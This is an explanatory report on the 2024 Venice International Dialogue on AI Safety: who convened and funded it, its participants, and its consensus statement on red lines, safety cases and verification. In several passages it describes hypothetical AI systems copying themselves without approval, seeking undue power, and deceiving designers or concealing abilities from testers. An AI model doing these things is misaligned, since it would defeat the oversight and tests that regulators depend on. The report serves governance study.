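# The 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety: who convened it, how it worked and where it fits in the series

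## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what had they agreed before Venice?

From 5 to 8 September 2024, AI scientists from China, North America, Europe and Singapore met in Venice with governance experts and former officials, and agreed on a statement calling AI safety a "global public good". It was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invitation-only meetings where scientists from China and elsewhere discuss extreme risks from AI, such as people using it to build weapons of mass destruction or losing control of it. Meaghan Tobin, who covered the Venice meeting for the *New York Times*, described the series as a rare venue for Chinese and Western scientists to engage with each other while their governments compete.

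Each meeting has ended with a consensus statement that participants sign and publish, but that does not bind any government or company. By June 2026 there had been five meetings, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The two before Venice were at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024, and many of the ideas in the Venice statement first appeared at those meetings.

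### Track-two dialogue and the Pugwash model

*A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, calls formal negotiation between governments "track one" diplomacy. In a track-two dialogue, people from countries at odds with each other discuss a shared problem. They may know officials well, but everyone present understands that they speak for themselves and not for their governments. In track 1.5, a halfway form, officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts.

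In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) set out how such meetings might work for AI. Fynn Heide was the press contact for the first IDAIS meeting and signed its statement, so the guide is a fair indication of what at least one organiser had in mind. Guest and colleagues argued that dialogues could spread concern about AI safety, and understanding of it, among the people who shape AI around the world, and could help lead to deeper international cooperation. They advised organisers to keep private who said what, but to consider publishing an account of the discussion afterwards. One reason was that the American and Chinese sides might each hold back from safety measures because they expect the other not to follow, and a public record that experts in both countries are worried could help to avoid that. They also recommended inviting people from third countries, partly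 so that outsiders would be less inclined to see the event as a contest between the United States and China.

They also thought a dialogue could do harm. Participants might share technical insights that help others build more powerful systems, or damage their reputations at home by dealing with a rival. They expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than their counterparts, which could limit what they were free to say.

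People usually cite the Pugwash conferences as the precedent for the dialogues. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein among others, that urged scientists to confer about the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the organisation that grew out of that meeting held conferences once or twice a year, by invitation only and often on a personal recommendation, and how its members hoped to pass their ideas discreetly to governments through political contacts. British Pugwash, in *What is Pugwash?*, credits the movement's working groups with contributing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968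 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The movement shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who founded the series, told Tobin that talks between American and Soviet scientists had helped bring about the coordination that averted nuclear catastrophe. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels presents the dialogues as a similar exchange for the age of AI.

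The comparison describes the format well but is less reliable as a forecast. Even by British Pugwash's account, the first of those treaties came six years after the first conference, and the scientists never escaped politics in the meantime. Kraft and Sachse write that Pugwash's leaders insisted on their neutrality, yet had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while Western critics called them communist stooges. Guest and colleagues point out that Eaton's funding made this worse, because Americans saw him as biased towards communism. They add that Chinese scientists had relatively little to do with Pugwash. Its record therefore offers few direct lessons about working with China, although they think the Soviet case may be the better guide to China's relationship with the United States today.

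The same tension appears in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), which the London think tank Chatham House published in July, two months before Venice. Governments do not agree on what AI safety is. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union all regulate according to risk but define the levels of risk differently, while China puts more weight on sovereignty, social stability and national security. Talks led by states therefore turn political even when the states share a goal. The paper argues that scientists find such talks easier because they argue from evidence and can admit uncertainty, while political leaders are under pressure to sound sure. It cites the Beijing dialogue as evidence that exchanges between scientists can continue despite geopolitical rivalry.

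It warned that "scientific venues are not inherently free from political influence". Some scientists bring their own political bias, and policymakers can co-opt "independent" experts, reframe their findings or blame them. The warning applies with some force to IDAIS, whose signatories recommend laws, institutions and budgets. Chatham House's main examples of success, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led, mainly assess evidence. Guest and colleagues had left the climate panel out of their precedents partly because it is less focused on influencing policy than a safety dialogue might be.

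### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Four senior scientists convened the first meeting, and the invitations went out in their names. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The three partner organisations were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley; FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety; and the Ditchley Foundation, which brings people together for frank conversation across political divides. FAR.AI did the practical work. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), written by FAR.AI staff, says that it "organized and facilitated"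 the event.

Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended and that only some of them signed the statement. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four held posts at institutions in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Two others, Heide and FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, were among the organisers.

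The signatories wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". Their main reasons were that malicious people could misuse the most advanced systems, whose safety filters were easy to bypass, and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They also worried that AI could destabilise existing institutions even when it does what its designers intend, a concern less common in such texts.

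The signatories asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, before anyone creates, sells or uses it. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of the leading developers. Governments would define red lines, things an AI system must never do or enable. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross a red line, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The statement doesn't list the red lines, which were left for the Beijing meeting.

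The signatories called AI safety "a global public good" that deserves public and private investment, and said advances should be "shared widely". A global public good benefits people in all countries, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. A method for keeping an AI system under control is an example, because a Chinese laboratory that adopts it takes nothing away from an American one. The phrase later became the headline of the Venice statement.

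In the second passage, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that follows the field, reported that 24 experts, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, made the same proposal in an article published at about the same time. Concordia AI thought the standing of the Chinese conveners would help the proposals in China. It also noted that China already required algorithm registration and security reviews, though these were not designed for the dangers of the most advanced systems. On registration, the signatories were therefore asking Beijing to extend an existing practice to a new purpose.

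This first meeting took place at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023. The series now calls it "IDAIS-Oxford" because Ditchley Park is near Oxford. The dates come from Tsinghua University and from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the meeting 31 October, but that is the date of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, and the release says the meeting took place "earlier this month".

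The scientists first met at Ditchley, not at Bletchley Park as Gardels wrote in *Noema Magazine*. Bletchley Park hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, on 1 and 2 November (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Gardels probably confused the two because the names sound alike and the scientists released their statement just before the summit opened. One purpose of the Ditchley meeting was to inform talks between governments.

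### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI. Guest and colleagues describe the academy as a quasi-governmental organisation that receives money from the central government and the city, and as a leading developer of frontier models. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined Bengio and Yao.

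The first day went to discussion. The scientists compared research agendas in AI safety and talked through possible systems of regulation, as FAR.AI recounts in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and they came out of it with a statement. It supplied what the Ditchley text had lacked, a list of red lines. There are five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

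- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers building a new system as capable as itself or more so.
- It should not take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
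- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are worded more strictly than the line on power. They cover what a system is able to do, so a system could breach them before it had done any damage, whereas the line on power covers only what a system does. The first line does not forbid a company to use AI to build better AI, as long as people approve and take part. The fifth line, on deception, protects the other four, because tests for them would be worthless if a system could reliably fool its testers.

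Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are hard for a regulator to measure. The signatories recognised this and asked for methods to turn the red lines into practical tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it at future dialogues. Developers would bear the burden of proof, which they might meet through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

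For enforcement, the signatories repeated the call for registration and extended it to training runs (the computations that produce a model) above certain thresholds. They also added an economic sanction that was not in the Ditchley statement. An international audit would check each country's rules against a global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. They again asked for one third of research budgets.

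On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the event, wrote that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it did not name them or mention any undertaking by them. Its account is therefore evidence of little more than that the scientists got a hearing.

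Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Neither Zhang nor Li had previously voiced major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, and the newsletter noted that their signatures did not commit their companies to anything. It also listed UK government officials among the signatories, which would put the meeting closer to track 1.5 than to track two.

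Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, as describing "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. Some of that agreement was to be expected. Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to choose people who are keen to work with others on AI safety, and a group selected that way will agree more readily than the field as a whole. The signatories also differed on particulars when speaking for themselves. In the same month, HongJiang Zhang, who had signed both statements, called for at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research and development to go to safety and security. Concordia AI welcomed this as apparently Zhang's first public call for a minimum level of safety spending, but noted that it fell short of the one third in the statements.

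## Who convened, organised, hosted and paid for the Venice meeting?

Four scientists convened the Venice meeting, the Safe AI Forum organised it, and the Berggruen Institute provided the building. Nobody involved appears to have said publicly who paid for it. Accounts of the meeting tend not to distinguish these roles clearly, partly because several use "hosted" for the Forum's role, even though the meeting took place in the Institute's building.

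### The conveners

FAR.AI announced the results in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which names Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang as the conveners. The same four had convened the Ditchley meeting. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, lists Geoffrey Hinton as a fifth convener and says the five had convened the dialogue "again".

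FAR.AI's list of conveners is probably correct, because its staff organised the meeting and Hinton had not been a convener at Ditchley. He took part in the Venice meeting remotely, according to Tobin's report, which Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted. The word "convened" may have caused the confusion, since FAR.AI also uses it to mean "met" when it writes that leading scientists "convened in Venice".

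The accounts of the Venice meeting do not include the invitations or refusals, so one can only infer how much the conveners' names helped to attract participants. An invitation from Yao lowers the risk to a Chinese researcher's reputation that Guest and colleagues had warned of, because a very senior colleague is already taking that risk. Portside's reprint describes Yao as the teacher of a Tsinghua course whose students went on to found many of China's top technology companies. Bengio and Russell could lower the risk for Western researchers in a similar way. The Forum could not have done this alone, because it was less than a year old and its founders were not well-known scientists.

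The signatures fit this explanation. According to IDAIS's published list, at least five of the Venice signatories held posts at Tsinghua, where Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both work, more than at any other institution. One of them, He Tianxing, worked at two institutes that Yao heads. Neither he nor Tang Jie, another Tsinghua professor, had signed either of the earlier statements. But Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, had signed in Beijing, and Russell's Berkeley colleague Dawn Song had signed at Ditchley, so some people may have come to Venice because they already knew the series.

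### The Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI

The dialogues are slightly older than the Safe AI Forum, which runs them. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Forum after working with FAR.AI to develop the Ditchley meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. A notice about the Forum, reposted by Ntchito as *Safe AI Forum (SAIF)*, dates the founding to late 2023.

Heide, the executive director, had worked on Chinese AI progress and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and before that on Chinese data and technology policy at three other organisations, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*. McGurk, the managing director, had led a Meta engineering team working on data transparency and academic partnerships, and had been a technology consultant at Deloitte, according to his profile, *Conor McGurk*.

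At the time of the Venice meeting, the Forum was still a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lets a new project operate under its legal status. The charity receives and holds the project's donations and is legally responsible for how they are spent, while the founders run the work from day to day. The arrangement is common in the United States because many donors give only to organisations with 501(c)(3) status, the tax-exempt status of American charities, which a new group has to apply for. FAR.AI started the same way, spending most of 2022 as a project of another charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*.

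FAR.AI's tax filing for 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, lists McGurk as a full-time member of FAR.AI's staff with the title "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director". It is therefore correct to say that the Safe AI Forum organised the Venice meeting, and not quite wrong to say that FAR.AI did. In *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), Adam Gleave credited the Forum's team but presented that year's two dialogues as part of FAR.AI's own record.

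Heide, McGurk and their colleagues Isabella Duan and Saad Siddiqui also signed the statement, as did Gleave and Dawn Nakagawa, the president of the Berggruen Institute. The organisations that put on the meeting therefore account for six signatures out of a little over 30, which matters if the number of signatures is treated as a measure of expert opinion.

FAR.AI gives different dates for the Forum's independence. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* places it in the "latter half of 2024", while the profiles of Heide and McGurk say 2025. Gleave's review, written in December 2024, still describes the team as "fiscally sponsored by FAR.AI". *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (1 May 2025) gives the fullest account. In it, FAR.AI says that it always intended the sponsorship to be temporary, that the two teams began transferring the work once the Forum had obtained 501(c)(3)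 status, and that the transfer was now complete.

These dates probably refer to the start and end of one process. A donor's records support this, because they list a 2024 grant to a "Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute", which suggests that the new body could already take money in its own name while FAR.AI was still sponsoring the team. The discrepancy makes no difference for the Venice meeting, because FAR.AI still called the Forum its fiscally sponsored project in its announcement of 15 September 2024.

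The two organisations separated on friendly terms and said they would stay in close contact, and Gleave joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. Besides the dialogues, the Safe AI Forum does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. It has also offered to supervise researchers through MATS, a training programme in AI safety. The projects it proposes in MATS's *Safe AI Forum* include drafting possible agreements between the United States and China and studying how each side could verify that the other was keeping to them.

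### The Berggruen Institute and Casa dei Tre Oci

The Berggruen Institute is a think tank named after its co-founder Nicolas Berggruen, a billionaire philanthropist. It publishes *Noema Magazine*. The meeting took place at Casa dei Tre Oci, a house on the Venetian island of Giudecca. Tobin wrote that Berggruen owns the building, while Gardels, in *Noema*, called it the Institute's. Both could be right if Berggruen owns the building and the Institute uses it.

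FAR.AI describes the Institute as a partner in the event but does not explain what the partnership involved beyond the venue. Nakagawa took part in the discussions and signed the statement, so the Institute did more than provide a place to meet. There is no sign that it chose the participants or set the agenda. Its choice of Venice had a practical advantage because the city, like Ditchley but unlike Beijing, was outside both of the countries whose rivalry had prompted the dialogues.

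The Institute's involvement matters most when reading the coverage. The article in *Noema* is one of the fuller accounts of Venice and reprints the statement's recommendations at length. But Gardels, who wrote it, co-founded the Institute and advises it, as the magazine discloses, so the article's praise is the host's praise for its own event. Some of that praise is also mistaken. Gardels presented the statement as the "first-ever consensus" between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Ditchley signatories had used the phrase "global public good", and proposed regulation to go with it, eleven months earlier.

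Gardels also hoped that "disinterested scientists" could offset the influence of the companies building AI. That description fits many of the participants, but not all. Sam Bowman, who signed in Venice, worked at the American company Anthropic, and Tang Jie was chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI as well as a professor.

### The money

The Forum "does not receive funding from any corporate AI labs", according to IDAIS. The series' signatories ask governments to license, inspect and restrict those companies, so if the companies had paid for the meetings, critics could have dismissed the statements as an attempt by the leading firms to write their own rules.

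The assurance covers the Forum but not its sponsor, FAR.AI, which does paid work for companies that build advanced AI. FAR.AI's current policy limits income from them to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. The share must have been much lower in 2024, because the filing on Siviq shows that services of any kind brought in only $429,000 of FAR.AI's $24.3 million revenue, or less than 2 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from donations and grants, and the filing's summary does not name the donors. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI thanked a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. That money came in 2025, after the Venice meeting, and went to FAR.AI's own work.

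Several philanthropic grants to the Forum are on record. The best documented come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped build Skype and gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *Initiative Committee* lists $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for "general support" of the dialogues. The committee does not take applications. Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters decide whom to support and then approach the recipients, so the grant suggests that Tallinn actively wanted the dialogues to continue.

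Tallinn gave a second grant in the same year, this time after an application. In the second half of 2024, twelve people assessed applicants for Tallinn by estimating how much good each additional sum would do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum. The named recipient was FAR AI, Inc., because it still sponsored the Forum. The other grant, of $500,000, went to the Forum's new institute. The two grants total $1.08 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no further grant to the Forum or the dialogues in its 2025 and 2026 rounds.

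A slightly larger sum came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513, according to Good Ventures, the foundation it works with. The grants were for the Forum's "work on AI policy", which could include the dialogues, but Good Ventures' entry gives no dates.

The Packard Foundation, a Californian charity, funded the dialogues later. Its record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists twelve-month grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

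These grants total about $2.7 million, and more than four fifths of it came from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Both also fund a great deal of other work on extreme risks from AI, the subject of the dialogues. At least until Packard joined them, the series therefore depended heavily on two funders who already shared its central concern. This does not show that either donor influenced what the scientists wrote.

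These grants do not establish who paid for the Venice meeting. Packard's grants began the following year, so they could not have. Most of Tallinn's $580,000 probably also arrived too late, because the Fund had paid only $40,000 of it in advance when it announced the results. The $500,000 could have covered some of the costs, but the Fund does not give the month of that grant, and the Forum could have spent general support on salaries or research instead of flights and hotels. Open Philanthropy's money is a possible source for the same reason, but its dates are unknown.

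As the Forum's sponsor, FAR.AI would normally have paid the Forum's expenses and recorded them in its own accounts. Those accounts show that the whole organisation spent $576,000 on travel and $433,000 on meals and catering in 2024. These totals also had to cover the Beijing dialogue and two large workshops that FAR.AI ran in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area, so Venice can account for only part of them. The Berggruen Institute may also have borne some of the cost, by lending the house free of charge or paying for guests, but neither it nor the Forum has published the terms.

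## How did the Venice meeting work, who took part and what did it agree?

The scientists first discussed how to stop AI systems from crossing the red lines they had agreed on in Beijing, and wrote a statement based on those discussions. They then presented it to a group of policymakers, some of whom also signed it. The statement proposes agreements between states to prepare for an AI emergency, a framework that would require developers to show that their systems are safe, and independent research on safety and on how to check claims about it.

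### The programme

The first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Ya-Qin Zhang heads. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Verification means checking whether developers, or other countries, are telling the truth about their systems. The statement addressed all four subjects.

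Governance scholars worked on the statement with the computer scientists. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, names two of these scholars: Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. According to the announcement, participants spent the first half of the event developing the statement, and policy experts joined for the latter part.

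Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) names three people who joined the meeting on the second day: Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes European technical standards for AI. The scientists presented the statement to them, and the group discussed how countries could put it into practice. All three signed, so the signatories include people who endorsed the statement after other signatories had drafted it. Nobody has said publicly whether the three asked for changes.

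Most accounts date the meeting to 5–8 September, including those of Tobin, AI Safety in China and FAR.AI's events page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. But FAR.AI's announcement gives 6–8 September. Both FAR.AI and Tsinghua AIR say the event lasted three days, which fits the later start, so people may have arrived on the 5th. The public accounts describe only the first two days. The scientists released the statement to the press on Monday 16 September.

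The organisers have not published a list of attendees, a timetable or the names of the drafters. The statement is fairly technical and well over a thousand words long, which is a lot for a large group to write in a day or so. Someone probably brought a draft, but no account mentions one. Withholding these details is consistent with the advice of Guest and colleagues, but outsiders therefore cannot tell which points were contentious or what anyone gave up to reach agreement.

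### The signatories

The number of signatories depends on the list. One has 33 names, while a copy of IDAIS's own list has 31, without Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song. Zhang's absence is almost certainly a mistake, because he was one of the conveners and a photographer took his picture in Venice with the other three. There is no comparable evidence about Song. The 33 fall roughly into six groups, though some people belong to more than one:

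- Computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Yang Yaodong of Peking University.
- Governance scholars, such as Hadfield, Xue and Robert Trager of Oxford.
- Former officials, such as Robinson, Fu Ying and Cuéllar, who was once a justice of California's Supreme Court.
- Staff of standards bodies and government agencies, such as Hallensleben, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, and Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore's AI Safety Institute.
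- Company researchers: Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI.
- The six people from the organisations that put on the meeting.

Twelve of the 33 held posts at institutions in mainland China, compared with four of the 19 at Ditchley. Excluding the six organisers, the Chinese share was 12 of 27. The Venice statement is therefore more of a joint Chinese and Western text than the Ditchley statement. Ong was a serving official, so the meeting was also closer to track 1.5 than a pure track-two dialogue would be.

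Only two signatories, Bowman and Tang, had posts at companies building the most advanced models, and both were also professors. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, who had signed in Beijing, did not sign in Venice. Most of the duties in the statement would fall on developers, so their near absence is a gap in the consensus.

Nineteen of the 33 had signed at least one of the earlier statements. On IDAIS's own lists the figure is 16 of 31, partly because they omit Conor McGurk from the first two meetings. On either count, more than half had already endorsed the series' ideas, which probably helped the group move quickly from naming red lines to enforcing them.

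The lists of signatories don't show who was in Venice, because at least four of the people on them took part remotely. Tobin reported that Hinton did, and Tsinghua AIR says that Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi did too. The four include one of the two governance scholars whom FAR.AI singled out. The lists are also not a reliable guide to the job titles people held in September 2024, since they describe Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner and he didn't win the prize until October.

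### Emergency preparedness agreements

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat AI safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from their competition to build more capable AI. Some press coverage missed this distinction. In *AI could soon be beyond our control*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that governments should think of AI itself as a global public good. The signatories' narrower claim does assume that scientists can share safety work without also sharing ways to build more powerful systems.

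Hadfield explained the need for emergency plans to Tobin by imagining that someone detects models starting to improve themselves: "who are you going to call?" The signatories' answer starts at home. Each state would set up an authority that can detect AI incidents and respond to them. (The English text says that states should "develop authorities", which could mean either legal powers or organisations. The official Chinese translation uses a word for government departments.)

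A new international body would bring these authorities together. It would ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including a register of models, rules on what developers must disclose, and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and write contingency plans. Over time, the body could set standards for verification, and states could hold one another to them through rewards and penalties, such as making access to their markets depend on compliance.

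That last idea came from the Beijing statement, where IDAIS had made it a firm condition. In Venice, IDAIS gave it as one example of a penalty that states might use.

The signatories wanted states to make these agreements regardless of how soon they expected very advanced AI to arrive. This was sensible, because experts disagree about the timing and a contingency plan is useful either way. The translation may reflect some of that disagreement. In the English version, many experts believe that AI systems surpassing human intelligence "will arrive imminently", while in the Chinese version, many people think only that they will arrive sooner than the coming decades.

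In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This goes far beyond preparing for emergencies because it would ban some systems. They gave the proposal one sentence and did not explain who would decide which models to ban.

### The safety assurance framework

FAR.AI wrote that the Venice meeting focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The signatories tried to do this with the safety assurance framework. A red line on its own gives a regulator little to act on until a system has crossed it or is about to, so the framework sets an early-warning threshold before each line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, but if a model is above it, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

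The signatories presented this as a way to harmonise AI companies' voluntary "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Developers would have to satisfy a national authority, so the proposal goes further than the pledges Quiroz-Gutierrez described.

Take the red line against an AI system copying itself without human approval. The signatories did not set any thresholds, so suppose that regulators choose the following one: in a controlled test, the model can rent a server and install software on it without help. A model that can do this has not copied itself, but it has some of the skills it would need. The framework might then work like this:

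1. A company registers a new model and tests it regularly for dangerous capabilities, as the state requires. Independent auditors check the results, with access to the company's staff, systems and records. The model fails the server test, so the company has to do little more.
2. A later version passes the server test. The company now has to make a safety case. It might argue that the model cannot reach the files that contain its own code and data, and estimate how often each safeguard would fail. For a sufficiently advanced system it would also describe its own organisation, such as who can stop a release and whether staff have an incentive to report problems.
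3. The state can require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it. If they are not convinced, the company has to improve its safeguards or its evidence.
4. Under the emergency agreements, the national authority tells its counterparts abroad that a model has reached the threshold, so that they can look for the same ability in models in their own countries.
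5. The company releases the model and continues to monitor it. Suppose the safety case assumed that the model would have no means of paying for a server. If a customer connects it to a bank account, an automatic check detects that the assumption no longer holds and shuts the model down safely.

The final step reflects the signatories' view that testing before release is not enough. They expected AI systems to interact increasingly with one another and with users, creating risks that are hard to predict. They also suggested central databases of AI incidents, reports on where critical systems use AI, and a personal duty for engineers to protect the public, like that of doctors and lawyers.

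The statement says that states "should mandate" testing and audits but "could require" experts' approval, so approval, the strongest power in the framework, is optional. The statement is also inconsistent about when developers must show that their systems are safe. Its summary calls for a safety case before deployment, while the detailed section says that developers must show that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross a red line. The difference is important for self-copying because a model might copy itself inside the company before any release.

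A more serious difficulty is that test results determine which models need a safety case, although the signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, or the model conceals it, the model stays below the threshold and gets only light scrutiny. The Beijing red line on deception covers a model that conceals an ability, but the Venice framework has no separate way of finding one. Independent auditors would help if a company hid its results, but they would help less if the model had deceived the company too.

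The signatories also did not say what should happen once a system has crossed a red line. At Ditchley, IDAIS (2023) had called for the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies. In Venice, the signatories left this to contingency plans that states had yet to write.

### Independent safety and verification research

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who did not take part in the dialogue, told Tobin that the United States and China each worry that slowing down for safety would let the other "zoom ahead". The signatories' response to that problem is research on verification, because a government takes less risk in keeping to an agreement if it can check whether its rival is doing the same.

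The research would first help states check whether their own developers' test results are genuine and whether the safeguards in a safety case are in place. Later, states might use the same methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories listed independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted methods that protect privacy, because neither a company nor a government will agree to an inspection that exposes its secrets to competitors. They also wanted researchers from different countries to develop the methods together and try to break them, since a country is unlikely to trust a device that its rival designed alone.

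A series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds would pay for this work and for basic safety research. The statement's summary says that governments and philanthropists should provide the money so that the research stays independent. The detailed section also lists corporations as funders. The signatories did not explain how the research would stay independent of companies that helped fund it, though part of its purpose is to check those companies' claims.

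### The two published texts

Two published versions of the statement differ on how large these funds should be. In the version Gardels printed in *Noema*, the funds should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development". In the IDAIS text, as the policy archive AGORA reproduces it, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

The version in *Noema* is more demanding than the earlier statements. At Ditchley and in Beijing, the signatories had asked developers to devote a third of their research budgets to safety, which a company could do with its own staff. The *Noema* version would require independent funds to reach that size. The AGORA version is less precise. It gives no figure, so a government could claim to have met it with almost any large sum.

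The two versions also define a safety case differently. In AGORA's copy it is a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. In *Noema* the developer has to show, in a transparent and explainable way, that the design achieves a low probability of harm, but the text gives no threshold for that probability. Safety cases in other industries usually combine measurements with argument, so "quantitative analysis" is a rather narrow description. The Chinese translation has no single term for "safety case" and in places uses one that means "safety report".

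The AGORA version is the safer one to quote, since Tsinghua AIR printed the same wording as the English original, and the official Chinese translation agrees with it on both points. Nobody has published the drafts or explained the changes, so there is no evidence that the AGORA version was a retreat from the one-third target or that the *Noema* version was a later attempt to restore it.

### Is the statement vague about the risks?

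Futurism, a technology news site, thought the recommendations were probably good but found the statement "relatively vague on what these exact risks are and how they may come about". On the text alone, this criticism is mostly fair. The opening names two dangers, loss of human control and malicious use, but describes neither. The only account of how harm might arise is a short passage on AI systems interacting with one another. The Ditchley statement was more specific, with its warnings about convincing misinformation and about terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

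The complaint is weaker if one reads the Venice statement together with the Beijing statement, which it refers to for the red lines. Those lines name specific dangers, such as self-copying, cyberattacks and deception. Gardels added a summary of them in brackets for *Noema* readers, but anyone who read only the official text had to look them up. Even then, the Beijing list sets out what AI systems must not do, but doesn't explain how they might come to do it.

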